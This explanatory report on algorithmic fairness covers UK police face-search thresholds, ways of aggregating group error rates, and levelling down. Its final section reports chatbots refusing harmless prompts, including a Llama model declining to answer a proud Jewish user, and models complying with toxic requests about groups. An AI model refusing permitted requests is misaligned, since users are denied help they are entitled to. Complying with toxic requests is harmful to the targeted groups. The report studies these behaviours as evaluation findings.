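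A single threshold can also hide discrimination. Suppose that 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and the court detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. A tool gives Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40% depending on their risk, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated, yet the court detains the riskiest Black defendants and no white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who devised the example, found no evidence that anyone had done this on purpose, but carelessness could have the same result.

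They still leaned towards a single threshold, partly because US courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to race-specific thresholds. They suggested other ways to reduce the harm, such as raising the threshold for everybody, as UK police did, or supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them, which makes a false positive less serious.

### Testing the police's face-search tool

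UK police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs in the Police National Database of people whom police have detained in the past. The Home Office commissioned a test of the matching algorithm, which is made by the company Cognitec. Forces run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the ministry's *Summary* (2025) of the test. The full results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published in December 2025.

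The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had another photograph in the reference set and 3,914 for volunteers who had none. The correct match rate, a true positive rate, is the share of the 3,513 searches that returned the right person. The false match rate, a false positive rate, is the share of the 3,914 searches that returned anyone, since any match was wrong.

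With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But if a suspect isn't on file, a search without a threshold returns a list of strangers. A higher threshold removes more strangers but also some correct matches.

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct match rate** | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| Asian | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
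| Black | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| White | 99.7% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| **False match rate** | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, all three groups had similar correct match rates, but false matches were very unequal. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the disparity had moved to missed matches, with the tool finding 97.9% of the Asian volunteers on file and only 86.9% of the Black volunteers on file.

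The disadvantage also shifted to a different group when the threshold rose. At 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90, Black men had the lowest correct match rate, 83.0%, compared with 90.1% for Black women, although that difference could be due to chance.

The two errors also harm different people. A false match harms somebody on file who may become a suspect, not the unknown person in the picture, though the two are usually of the same ethnicity and sex. A miss in a criminal case mainly harms victims and the public, so a low correct match rate for Black suspects is not obviously unfair to Black people. It would be if police were using the tool to identify someone missing or dead, as they also do.

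The share of false matches each group receives also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. White men then received 29% of the false top matches, more than any other group, because police arrest so many of them. Black women received 9%, though they were only about 1% of the people arrested.

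### What a higher threshold buys

A police force can apply the cost formula to these results, even though the scores aren't probabilities, by comparing what it gains and loses each time it raises the threshold. Suppose it runs 2,000 searches and the right person is on file in half of them.

- Going from 0.75 to 0.80 avoids 104 false matches and loses 5 correct ones.
- Going from 0.80 to 0.85 avoids 25 false matches and loses 16 correct ones.
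- Going from 0.85 to 0.90 avoids 2 false matches and loses 55 correct ones.

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80 is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a false match. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 is worthwhile only if a false match is more than about 28 times as bad as a miss. If the two errors are equally bad, 0.85 is the best of the five settings.

The best setting also differs between groups. For Black suspects, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would avoid 49 false matches and lose 24 correct ones. For White suspects, it would lose 18 correct matches and avoid almost no false ones, because there were hardly any at 0.80.

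The argument for a single threshold applies to probabilities, and the same face-match score can correspond to different probabilities of a correct match for different groups. Suppose the right person is on file in only one search in ten. At a threshold of 0.80, about a third of the searches for Black suspects that returned anybody would have returned only the wrong people, compared with fewer than 1 in 200 for White suspects. To hold everyone to the same standard of evidence, police would have to require a higher score for Black suspects than for White ones. That might be legally difficult, and officers would have to guess a suspect's ethnicity from a blurred picture. A more practical solution is an algorithm whose scores correspond to the same probabilities for every group.

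### The police raise the threshold and lower it again

The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to Jones (2026), in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, learned of the bias that September. Wilding and Boffey, citing the council's documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the following month the council reversed its decision.

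The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold police now use. But according to the Home Office's summary, at that threshold the tool finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is on file. In the laboratory's test, the correct match rate reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, so police probably use one in that range, where the differences in false matches are large.

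### Why the fall from 56% to 14% does not measure lost safety

The fall from 56% to 14% in searches returning a possible match does not necessarily mean the tool lost three-quarters of its value, because a possible match may be the wrong person. The figures below show two ways 1,000 searches could produce the same fall.

| Out of 1,000 searches | Mostly false matches lost | Mostly correct matches lost |
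|---|---|---|
| Returned someone at the lower threshold | 560 | 560 |
| Of these, included the right person | 140 | 500 |
| Returned someone at the higher threshold | 140 | 140 |
| Of these, included the right person | 135 | 138 |
| Correct matches lost | 5 | 362 |

In one case, the higher threshold spared officers 415 useless results but missed five suspects that the lower threshold would have found. In the other, it missed 362 such suspects, which would seriously harm public safety.

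The laboratory's rates do not show which case is closer to the truth. Even at a threshold of 0.90, the tool found 91.9% of the people who were on file. If it did as well in real searches, and the share of searches that returned someone fell to 14%, then the right person was on file in at most about 15% of searches. For 56% of searches to have returned someone before the change, about 48% of the searches for people not on file would have had to produce false matches. That is well above the 32.6% that the laboratory found even at 0.70.

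Real searches probably differ from the test in two ways. The police database is about 100 times as large as the laboratory's reference set, so a stranger is more likely to have a close lookalike in it. Security camera pictures are also often much worse than the volunteers' photographs, which lowers the scores of correct matches. The higher threshold mainly removed false matches if the size of the database explains most of the fall, but it removed many correct ones if poor pictures explain it.

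The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) counted 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 searches of the database in 2023–24, or 1.5%. If other forces had the same success rate, 1,000 searches would yield about 15 leads, so most of the 420 results that disappeared could not have been useful. But many Scottish custody photographs are low-resolution, and Police Scotland does not track how its searches turn out. Forces elsewhere may do considerably better.

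Police could rerun searches from old cases in which other evidence, such as DNA, established who was in the picture. Running them at both thresholds would show how many correct matches the higher one loses. Police would also need to record how often officers pursued the wrong person. Without both numbers, the council couldn't know how much harm either decision did.

### The cases for and against the lower threshold

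The police have a reasonable argument that a false match does little harm. In a second written answer, from March 2026, Jones, a Home Office minister, said that a trained user and an investigating officer must both compare the faces. They must treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence, and follow other lines of enquiry before acting on it. But a miss could leave a rapist free. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false match, the formula gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 101, so officers should look at anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being the right person. By that reasoning, a low threshold is sensible even if most results are wrong.

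The argument depends on officers catching nearly all the false matches, and there is little evidence of how well they do this. The people the algorithm wrongly returns are those who look most like the suspect, so they are hard for a human to rule out too. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that operators were told to ignore the similarity scores and use their own judgement, but had no standards to keep those judgements consistent. Their training also did not cover bias in the algorithm.

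By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to documents seen by Wilding and Boffey. But nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match. In January 2026, police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case in which this type of face search was implicated, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. The government has asked the police inspectorate to look for other wrongful arrests.

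Critics also object to who is harmed. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told the reporters that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that false matches waste police time, so they can also reduce public safety. Liberty (2025), a civil rights group, condemned the police for continuing to roll out a system they knew was biased. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

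A low threshold may still be right for a murder or a rape, where a miss does great harm. It is much harder to defend for shoplifting, and police can use a different threshold for each crime under the formula. But the council's decision is hard to justify on the evidence it cited. The fall from 56% to 14% shows that officers had fewer results to look at, but it is very weak evidence of how many offenders they failed to find.

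### A better algorithm

Changing the threshold trades one error for the other. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the limits of such trades, known as the Pareto frontier. The frontier is the set of decision rules that can't become fairer without performing worse, or perform better without becoming less fair. A more accurate algorithm can move the frontier, as in the hypothetical improvement to Smart Check.

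The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same volunteers and the same numbers of searches. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that correct matches scored at least 3,981 and false matches at most 3,051, on a different scale from Cognitec's. At any threshold between those two scores, the algorithm made no mistakes in any group, so police using it on pictures like those in the test would not have to trade safety against fairness.

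When the new algorithm did make false matches, they were also spread more evenly across groups. The closest comparison is between Cognitec at a threshold of 0.80 and Idemia at a threshold of 2,212.

| | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct match rate | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| False match rate | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
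| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

Idemia does better than Cognitec on both overall rates, and the gap between Black and White subjects falls from about 5.5 percentage points to 0.9. White subjects have more false matches at this setting than with Cognitec, but a threshold above 3,051 removes those false matches too.

At very high thresholds, however, Idemia's new algorithm is hardly fairer than Cognitec's old one. When Idemia's overall correct match rate falls to 90.0%, its rate is 95.2% for Asian subjects and 85.1% for Black subjects, a gap of 10 points. Cognitec's gap was 11 points when its overall rate was 91.9%. The group with the lowest rate is Black women under Idemia, at 82.0%, but was Black men under Cognitec. Idemia's advantage is that police have no reason to set its threshold that high on the test pictures.

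Police will have to wait to use the new algorithm. Wilding and Boffey reported in 2025 that the Home Office expected it to be operational in 2026. In March 2026, Jones said that police would test it in the coming months, as part of a £26 million national system. In November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans to make independent testing for bias a legal requirement and said that forces could start rolling out the algorithm from 2027.

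The same announcement describes the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". That is true of the test at the right settings, but real searches will be harder. Blurred pictures will push the scores of some correct matches below 3,981, and a database of 19 million faces will probably push the scores of some false matches above 3,051. Once the scores of correct and false matches overlap, police will again have to choose between misses and false matches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the department will monitor accuracy and fairness in use, and that police can consider changing the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". If they do, a count of correct matches lost would be far more useful than another count of searches that returned someone.

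## Combining group results into one verdict

The test of the police's face-search tool gave a false match rate for each group at each threshold. With six groups and five possible thresholds, there are 30 rates. The Home Office can publish them all, but someone still has to decide which threshold police should use. Evaluators therefore often use a rule that turns the group rates into one number or ranking, and the choice of rule can reverse the verdict.

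### Six rules and three systems

Suppose the welfare office can choose between three fraud detectors, P, Q and R, which all catch the same amount of fraud. Two groups each have 1,000 honest claimants, and the harm is a needless investigation. P wrongly flags 2% of group 1 and 6% of group 2. Q wrongly flags 7% of both groups. R wrongly flags 1% of group 1 and 6.5% of group 2.

In the formulas below, r is a group's harm rate, s is its share of the population, and w is a weight the office chooses.

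| Rule | Formula | P | Q | R | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population total | sum of s × r | 4% | 7% | 3.75% | R |
| Largest gap | highest r − lowest r | 4 points | 0 | 5.5 points | Q |
| Largest ratio | highest r ÷ lowest r | 3 | 1 | 6.5 | Q |
| Worst-group rate | highest r | 6% | 7% | 6.5% | P |
| Weighted sum | sum of w × r, here with weights of ¼ and ¾ | 5% | 7% | 5.1% | P |
| Fixed order of priorities | highest r, then the next highest | 6%, 2% | 7%, 7% | 6.5%, 1% | P |

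An office that uses the total treats every needless investigation as equally bad, whoever suffers it. R causes 75, P causes 80 and Q causes 140. An office that uses the gap considers only the difference between the groups, so it treats 70 needless investigations in each group as no worse than none. An office that uses the ratio also ignores the total, and it judges rates of 0.2% and 0.1% to be as bad as rates of 60% and 30%.

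With the worst-group rate, harm to group 1 doesn't count as long as group 2 fares worse. A weighted sum sets how much harm to one group offsets harm to another. With the weights in the table, one investigation in group 2 counts as much as three in group 1. P beats R whenever group 2's weight is more than twice group 1's, but no positive weights make Q the best. A fixed order of priorities allows no such tradeoff, because the office looks at the second-worst group only to break a tie. An office could also rank different measures, such as total harm first and the gap second.

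Q wrongly flags 50 more people than P in group 1 and 10 more in group 2. Yet Q ranks best of the three on both the gap and the ratio, the two usual ways of comparing groups.

### When the gap shrinks and the ratio grows

The gap and the ratio can also disagree with each other, as they do for the face-search tool's false matches.

| Threshold | Black women | White women | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
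| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 56.7 points | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35.3 points | 12 |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 points | 99 |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2 points | none |

When the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap fell by more than four-fifths, while the ratio became about 20 times as large. Both groups had far fewer false matches. As the National Physical Laboratory points out, a higher threshold worsens the relative imbalance but reduces false matches for every group.

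The gap better shows how much extra harm the inequality does. In 1,000 searches for people not on file, the tool produced 567 more false matches for Black women than for White women at a threshold of 0.70, and 98 more at 0.80. The ratio is better for spotting a fault in the tool. If police searched for equal numbers from both groups at 0.80, about 99% of the false matches would come from searches for Black women. This justifies finding out what is wrong with the algorithm, but not lowering the threshold.

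Ratios are also unstable when one rate is close to zero. The 0.1% for White women probably rests on a single false match. Because of rounding alone, the true ratio in the test could be anywhere from about 66 to 198. At 0.85, the lower rate is zero, so there is no ratio.

As with the welfare office's flags, the ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts failures or successes, while the gap between the groups is the same either way. At 0.70, the tool correctly returned nobody in 28.4% of these searches for Black women and 85.1% for White women, a ratio of 0.33. At 0.80 the ratio was 0.90, so a test that compares success rates, like the four-fifths rule in US hiring, would show a large improvement.

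### The levelling-down objection

A preference for Q makes most sense if inequality is bad in itself. In a 1991 lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if so, any removal of inequality must be an improvement in at least one respect. On this view, it would be in one way better if sighted people lost their eyes, even if this did nothing for the blind.

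Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. He knew that most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, and so would never blind anyone. The objection is that they must still see something good in blinding someone, and many people cannot believe there is anything good about it.

Some egalitarians accept the implication. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin holds that undeserved inequality is unfair, so removing it is good in one respect, though often bad overall. He thinks the objection is persuasive because of a principle he calls the Slogan, according to which nothing can be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He rejects this principle on other grounds too, such as the common view that it is bad if the wicked fare better than the good, even if changing this would benefit nobody.

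Other egalitarians say that only a theory's overall verdicts matter, and the overall verdicts of their own theories are against blinding people. Parfit (2012) replied that a theory can reach the right verdicts and still give an implausible account of which facts make an outcome better.

Another way to avoid the objection is to take what Parfit called the deontic view, that inequality is not bad in itself but people can act unjustly by producing it. Someone who holds this view can say that there is a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps the people who are worse off. But the view may give no reason to correct inequalities that nobody caused, such as those that result from being born blind. This matters less for a fraud detector, since an agency chose it and is responsible for how its errors are distributed.

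People who accept the objection can still count any good effects that equality has. If group 2 learns that the office wrongly investigates its members three times as often, some of them may stop claiming money they need. But an office that chose Q over P for this reason would have to show that the effect was worth 60 more needless investigations.

A little algebra shows how much weight an evaluator can give to a gap before levelling down becomes attractive. Suppose the office adds λ (lambda) times the gap to the average harm rate. For two equal groups, where group 2 fares worse,

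average + λ × gap = (½ − λ) × r₁ + (½ + λ) × r₂.

When λ is 0, the formula is the average, and R is the best system. P scores better than R once λ exceeds 1/6. At 1/2, group 1's rate drops out and the formula becomes the worst-group rate. Above 1/2, group 1's rate has a negative weight, so the office can improve its score by harming more people in group 1 until the gap closes. Above 3/4, even Q scores better than P. An office can therefore give equality substantial weight without levelling down, provided it keeps λ at 1/2 or below.

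### Levelling down in machine learning

Developers can level down without meaning to. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose its true positive rates are 60% and 80%. The developers first reclassify some Black patients from low risk to high risk, starting with those the model is least sure about. This raises the rate for Black patients to 70% but also leads to more needless scans. If reclassifying more Black patients would cause too many needless scans, the developers can still close the gap by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, which lowers the rate for white patients to 70%. This second step helps no Black patients, and the model now misses another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer.

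Software tends to do this because a fairness measure requires equal rates but doesn't specify how high they should be, so the software looks for the most accurate model with equal rates. Changing the model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have some of these predictions. Moving both groups' rates part of the way therefore usually loses less accuracy than raising one group's rate all the way to the other's.

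Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the Fairlearn toolkit on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records used to predict who has a high income. When they required demographic parity, the share of women predicted to have a high income rose and the share of men fell. Developers who report only the gap between these shares would miss this, because the gap doesn't show which share changed.

These results did not show whether the men's loss was necessary for the women's gain. To find out, Mittelstadt and colleagues replaced the requirement of equal rates with a minimum rate that every group had to reach, which they call levelling up. They could then raise the women's rate to its level under demographic parity without lowering the men's, and the model was more accurate than before. They could also raise the women's rate to the men's original rate, but the model was then less accurate. These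 results are from the training data, but they show that the men's loss had not helped the women.

Levelling up has drawbacks too. A higher rate of positive predictions usually brings more false positives, which in cancer screening means needless scans. Levelling up may also be impossible if the benefit is scarce. If a clinic has only 100 scans to give, more for one group means fewer for another. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses that limited resources make unavoidable from those that come from how a method enforces fairness.

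Levelling down has also occurred in practice. Under a legal settlement, Meta agreed to reduce differences between the groups who see certain adverts. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced those differences but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities. Nothing in the compliance measures prevented this. One remedy would be to set a baseline for each group that it must not fall below. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that combining equality with such baselines makes it impossible to level down the better-off group. If P were the welfare office's present system and its rates were the baselines, Q would fail for both groups.

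Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes serve a larger purpose. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages in Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the law. Supporters of same-sex marriage welcomed this as a temporary step towards extending the right. By contrast, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents share them. Both places treated everyone equally, but only Benton County did so to help the excluded group. A developer could hold back a product's performance for its main customers until it worked for everyone else. But that takes a deliberate plan, and most levelling down by software is accidental.

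### Putting the worst-off group first

An office that chooses the system with the lowest worst-group rate will never choose Q over P. Researchers call this minimax fairness, because it minimises the maximum. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, define the best model as

h* = argmin over h of [max over k of εₖ(h)],

where h is a model, k is a group, and εₖ(h) is the model's error rate in that group. To find it, they train a model, increase the weight of the groups in which it makes the most errors, and train again, many times over. The final system picks one of these models at random for each decision, so two identical claimants might get different results.

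A minimax model is at least as good for every group as any available model with equal error rates across groups. If a model has the same error rate, g, in every group, its worst-group rate is g. The minimax model has the lowest possible worst-group rate, so its error rate can't be above g in any group.

But minimax fairness can make one group much worse off to help another slightly. Suppose a fourth fraud detector, S, wrongly flags 5.9% of each group. A minimax rule would select S over P because its worst-group rate is lower. Choosing S over P would spare one person in group 2 a needless investigation but subject 39 more people in group 1 to one.

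The rule also fails if it covers only one kind of error, because an office can get a false positive rate of zero in every group by never flagging anybody. Diana and colleagues therefore also consider a relaxed version, which minimises total errors while keeping every group's rate below a cap. Among the three original systems, the office would choose P with a cap of 6% and R with a cap of 6.5%.

When there are more than two groups, several models may have the same worst-group rate. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) break the tie in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*. Among the models with the lowest worst-group rate, they look for the lowest second-worst rate, then the lowest third-worst, and so on.

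A strict order is very sensitive to small measurement errors. For example, one model might have error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% in three groups, and another 50.2%, 0% and 50%. The first ranks higher because its worst-group rate is 0.2 points lower. But if the developers wrongly estimated that the lowest possible worst-group rate was 50.1%, they could use each model half the time, which would give rates of 50.1%, 25% and 25%. This 0.1-point error would halve the second group's error rate and raise the third group's from 0% to 25%. Diana and colleagues developed an approximate version of the rule to deal with this problem.

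### Giving extra weight to the worse off

Parfit's Priority View is a middle position between the total, which doesn't depend on who is worst off, and minimax fairness, which depends only on the worst-off group. It holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. Parfit compared this to altitude, since people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe whether or not other people are lower down. The Priority View likewise depends on how badly off people are in absolute terms, so levelling down does not improve anything.

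A welfare function can turn this idea into a score. One simple version squares each group's harm rate and adds the results. A lower total is better.

- P: 2² + 6² = 40
- Q: 7² + 7² = 98
- R: 1² + 6.5² = 43.25
- S: 5.9² + 5.9² = 69.62

P is now the best, and S is far behind. Moving from R to P worsens the score by 3 through extra harm to group 1 but improves it by 6.25 through reduced harm to group 2. The exponent determines how much priority the worse-off group gets. With an exponent of 1, the score is the ordinary total and R is best. P becomes best at an exponent just below 1.5, and with very large exponents the ranking approaches that of the worst-group rate. Q is never best because it is worse than P for both groups.

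However, Parfit was writing about people, and a group's harm rate does not show how badly off its members are. An honest claimant who loses a month's benefits is just as badly off if this rarely happens to others in their group. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It* (2024) criticises earlier work for not explaining why a rule that favours the worst off should apply to groups. The case for extra weight is stronger if group 2 is also poorer, because losing a payment harms poorer people more. But then the weight should depend on income, and poor members of group 1 should get it too.

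### Five measures in one score

Some evaluators combine several fairness measures into a composite score. In *mFARM*, Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) did this for language models that advise on medical decisions. They used hospital records to ask four small open models whether patients needed emergency care and whether they should receive opioid painkillers. Each case came in 13 versions, one with no mention of race or gender and 12 with descriptions such as "Black female". The medical facts were identical across versions, so the researchers could see how the description alone changed a model's predictions.

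The framework has five measures:

- Mean difference: whether predicted probabilities are consistently higher or lower for some groups.
- Absolute deviation: whether mentioning some groups moves predictions further from the neutral version, in either direction, than mentioning others.
- Variance heterogeneity: whether predictions are more spread out for some groups.
- Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance: whether the whole distribution of predictions for a group differs from the neutral one.
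- Correlation difference: whether the effect of mentioning a group depends on how high the neutral prediction was.

These measures can reveal problems that an average would hide. In an invented example from the paper, four patients in one group get probabilities between 0.68 and 0.72. Four clinically identical patients in another group get 0.95, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.50. Both groups average 0.70, but the second group's predictions are far less reliable.

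Each measure gives a score from 0 to 1, with 1 as the fairest. The mFARM score is their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product. Adappanavar and colleagues then combine it with accuracy in what they call the FAB score:

FAB = 2 × mFARM × accuracy ÷ (mFARM + accuracy).

This makes it harder for a model to score well by giving every patient the same answer.

A combined score still hides a good deal. On the painkiller task, the models BioLlama and Qwen had almost the same mFARM score (0.674 and 0.669), but BioLlama did worse on mean difference (0.62 against 0.77) and Qwen did much worse on absolute deviation (0.45 against 0.73). A hospital would need to know about these differences to decide what to fix. The mFARM score also doesn't show which patients a model puts at a disadvantage.

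Adappanavar and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that success on one measure could not make up for failure on another. The geometric mean prevents this only when a score is close to zero, since halving one of the five scores lowers the combined score by just 13%. Both models had perfect scores on variance and on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure. The geometric means of their other three scores are only 0.54 and 0.50, but including the two perfect scores raises them to about 0.69 and 0.66. A developer could therefore make a model look fairer by adding measures that the model passes easily. A measure also scores a perfect 1 if its test finds no statistically significant difference, which is more likely when there are fewer patients.

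The FAB score can rise while fairness falls. Extra training on the emergency task raised the accuracy of the model Mistral from 51% to 73% but lowered its mFARM score from 0.916 to 0.675. Its FAB score still rose, from 0.658 to 0.702. (One table in the paper gives the earlier mFARM score as 0.716, but only 0.916 fits the FAB score.) The gain in accuracy may well have justified the loss of fairness, since 51% is hardly better than guessing on a task where half the answers are yes. But a hospital that saw only the FAB score would not know that fairness had fallen.

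### Keeping the choice visible

An evaluator can rule out some systems without any weights. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier. If the measures are the harm rates of the two groups, P and R both dominate Q, so the office can discard Q and choose between the other two. Choosing P over R means needlessly investigating ten more people in group 1 to spare five in group 2, a tradeoff that officials and claimants can debate without knowing any statistics.

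The result depends on which measures the evaluator uses. If the office compares the systems on average harm rate and gap, Q stays on the frontier because it has the smallest gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same problem with the Adult data. When they plotted accuracy against demographic parity, the fairest model on the frontier gave everybody the same answer, and the better-off group's rate of positive predictions fell steadily as the models became more equal. When they plotted accuracy against the lowest group's rate instead, this levelling down disappeared. Plotting the groups' rates is therefore safer than plotting the gap between them.

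A frontier is less useful when there are many measures. With six groups and two kinds of error there are twelve rates, and a system that is clearly best on just one of them stays on the frontier, however bad it is on the other eleven. Tolerances can narrow the choice. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that lets a developer set the largest acceptable gap for demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at the same time. It then looks for the smallest adjustment to a model's scores that meets all three limits. A developer can run it with different limits to see how much performance would drop under a stricter limit on one measure.

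The face-search results are simple enough to judge directly. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80 removes most of the false matches for both Black and White women, and lowers each group's correct match rate by at most 0.3 points. Few people who knew that would choose 0.75, even though it is the fairer setting by the ratio of false match rates.

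## Chatbot safety broken down by group

The face-search test sorted errors by the ethnicity and sex of the person in the picture. An evaluator can sort a chatbot's errors by the people its answers are about or by the people who use it. If a chatbot writes insulting jokes about French people but not about Mexicans, it protects Mexicans better, no matter who asks for them. The same diet advice may be harmless for most users but dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder. Most of the evidence on both kinds of error comes from outside researchers, who often test small or older models.

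### Refusing too much and too little

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measures over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The prompts come from four English datasets. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. XSTest has 450 prompts, in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones. BOLD has about 7,200 harmless prompts taken from Wikipedia. ToxiGen has about 251,000 prompts, half toxic and half harmless, on 13 groups of people. Two AI judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled every answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The main results use Llama's labels.

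These are four of the models' results on OR-Bench:

| | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation (−0.032) with the rate of answering harmful ones. Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B fit a simple trade-off in which a model that refuses more is safer. But Qwen-2.5-7B is about as safe as Llama-3-8B with far fewer needless refusals, and Airavata, an Indian model, does badly on both measures.

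That correlation depends heavily on Airavata, however. Among the other models in the paper's results, it is about −0.4, which would be a moderate trade-off, but with so few models, a correlation of that size could arise by chance. Qwen's results still show that a model can give few harmful answers without many needless refusals, at least on these prompts. A model's refusal rate can vary widely between sets of prompts. Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.56% of those in XSTest.

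### Which groups the models protected

The results by group come from ToxiGen. The table gives the harmful compliance rate for toxic prompts about four of the 13 groups.

| | Women | Jewish people | Muslims | People with mental disabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20% | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.13% | 0.59% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Jais-7B | 3.80% | 2.54% | 1.37% | 2.52% |
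| Airavata-7B | 4.58% | 3.69% | 3.95% | 8.99% |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups, but their figures give this little support. Airavata's 8.99% for mental disability is the highest group rate in the audit, but Airavata was the only model that did worse on mental disability than on every other group. Averaged over the other models, the harmful compliance rate was 0.36% for mental disability and 0.47% for women. The paper also quotes a DeepSeek model describing mentally ill people as pathetic and hopeless, but DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers less often for mental disability than for any other group.

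The evidence of unequal over-refusal is better. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 11.52% of those about Latino people and 16.32% of those about Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, replied to a message from someone proud to be Jewish that it could not write anything that might seem discriminatory. Llama-3.1-8B also had one of its highest harmful compliance rates on prompts about Jewish people. Making the model refuse more often would reduce harmful compliance but increase over-refusal, so the model needs to get better at telling hostile prompts from friendly ones.

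The two judges' results correlated strongly for over-refusal (0.990) but only weakly for harmful compliance (0.356). Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with Llama as judge and 1.12% with Qwen, a tenfold difference that is larger than the model's fivefold difference between women and Muslims. A manual check does not settle which judge was right. The paper reports that a person agreed with Llama on 47 of 50 disputed answers and with Qwen on 41, but those counts could total at most 50 if the judges disagreed about all 50 answers.

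### Adjusting for the mix of prompts

A raw refusal rate can make a model look biased even if it treats every group alike. Suppose a model refuses 60% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, regardless of which group they are about, and that 70% of the prompts about one group are toxic but only 30% of those about another. The model will refuse 45% of all prompts about the first group and 25% of those about the second, a gap that comes entirely from the choice of prompts.

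Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating what each group's refusal rate would be if its prompts had the same mix as the whole test:

adjusted refusal rate = P(refusal | group, toxic) × P(toxic) + P(refusal | group, harmless) × P(harmless).

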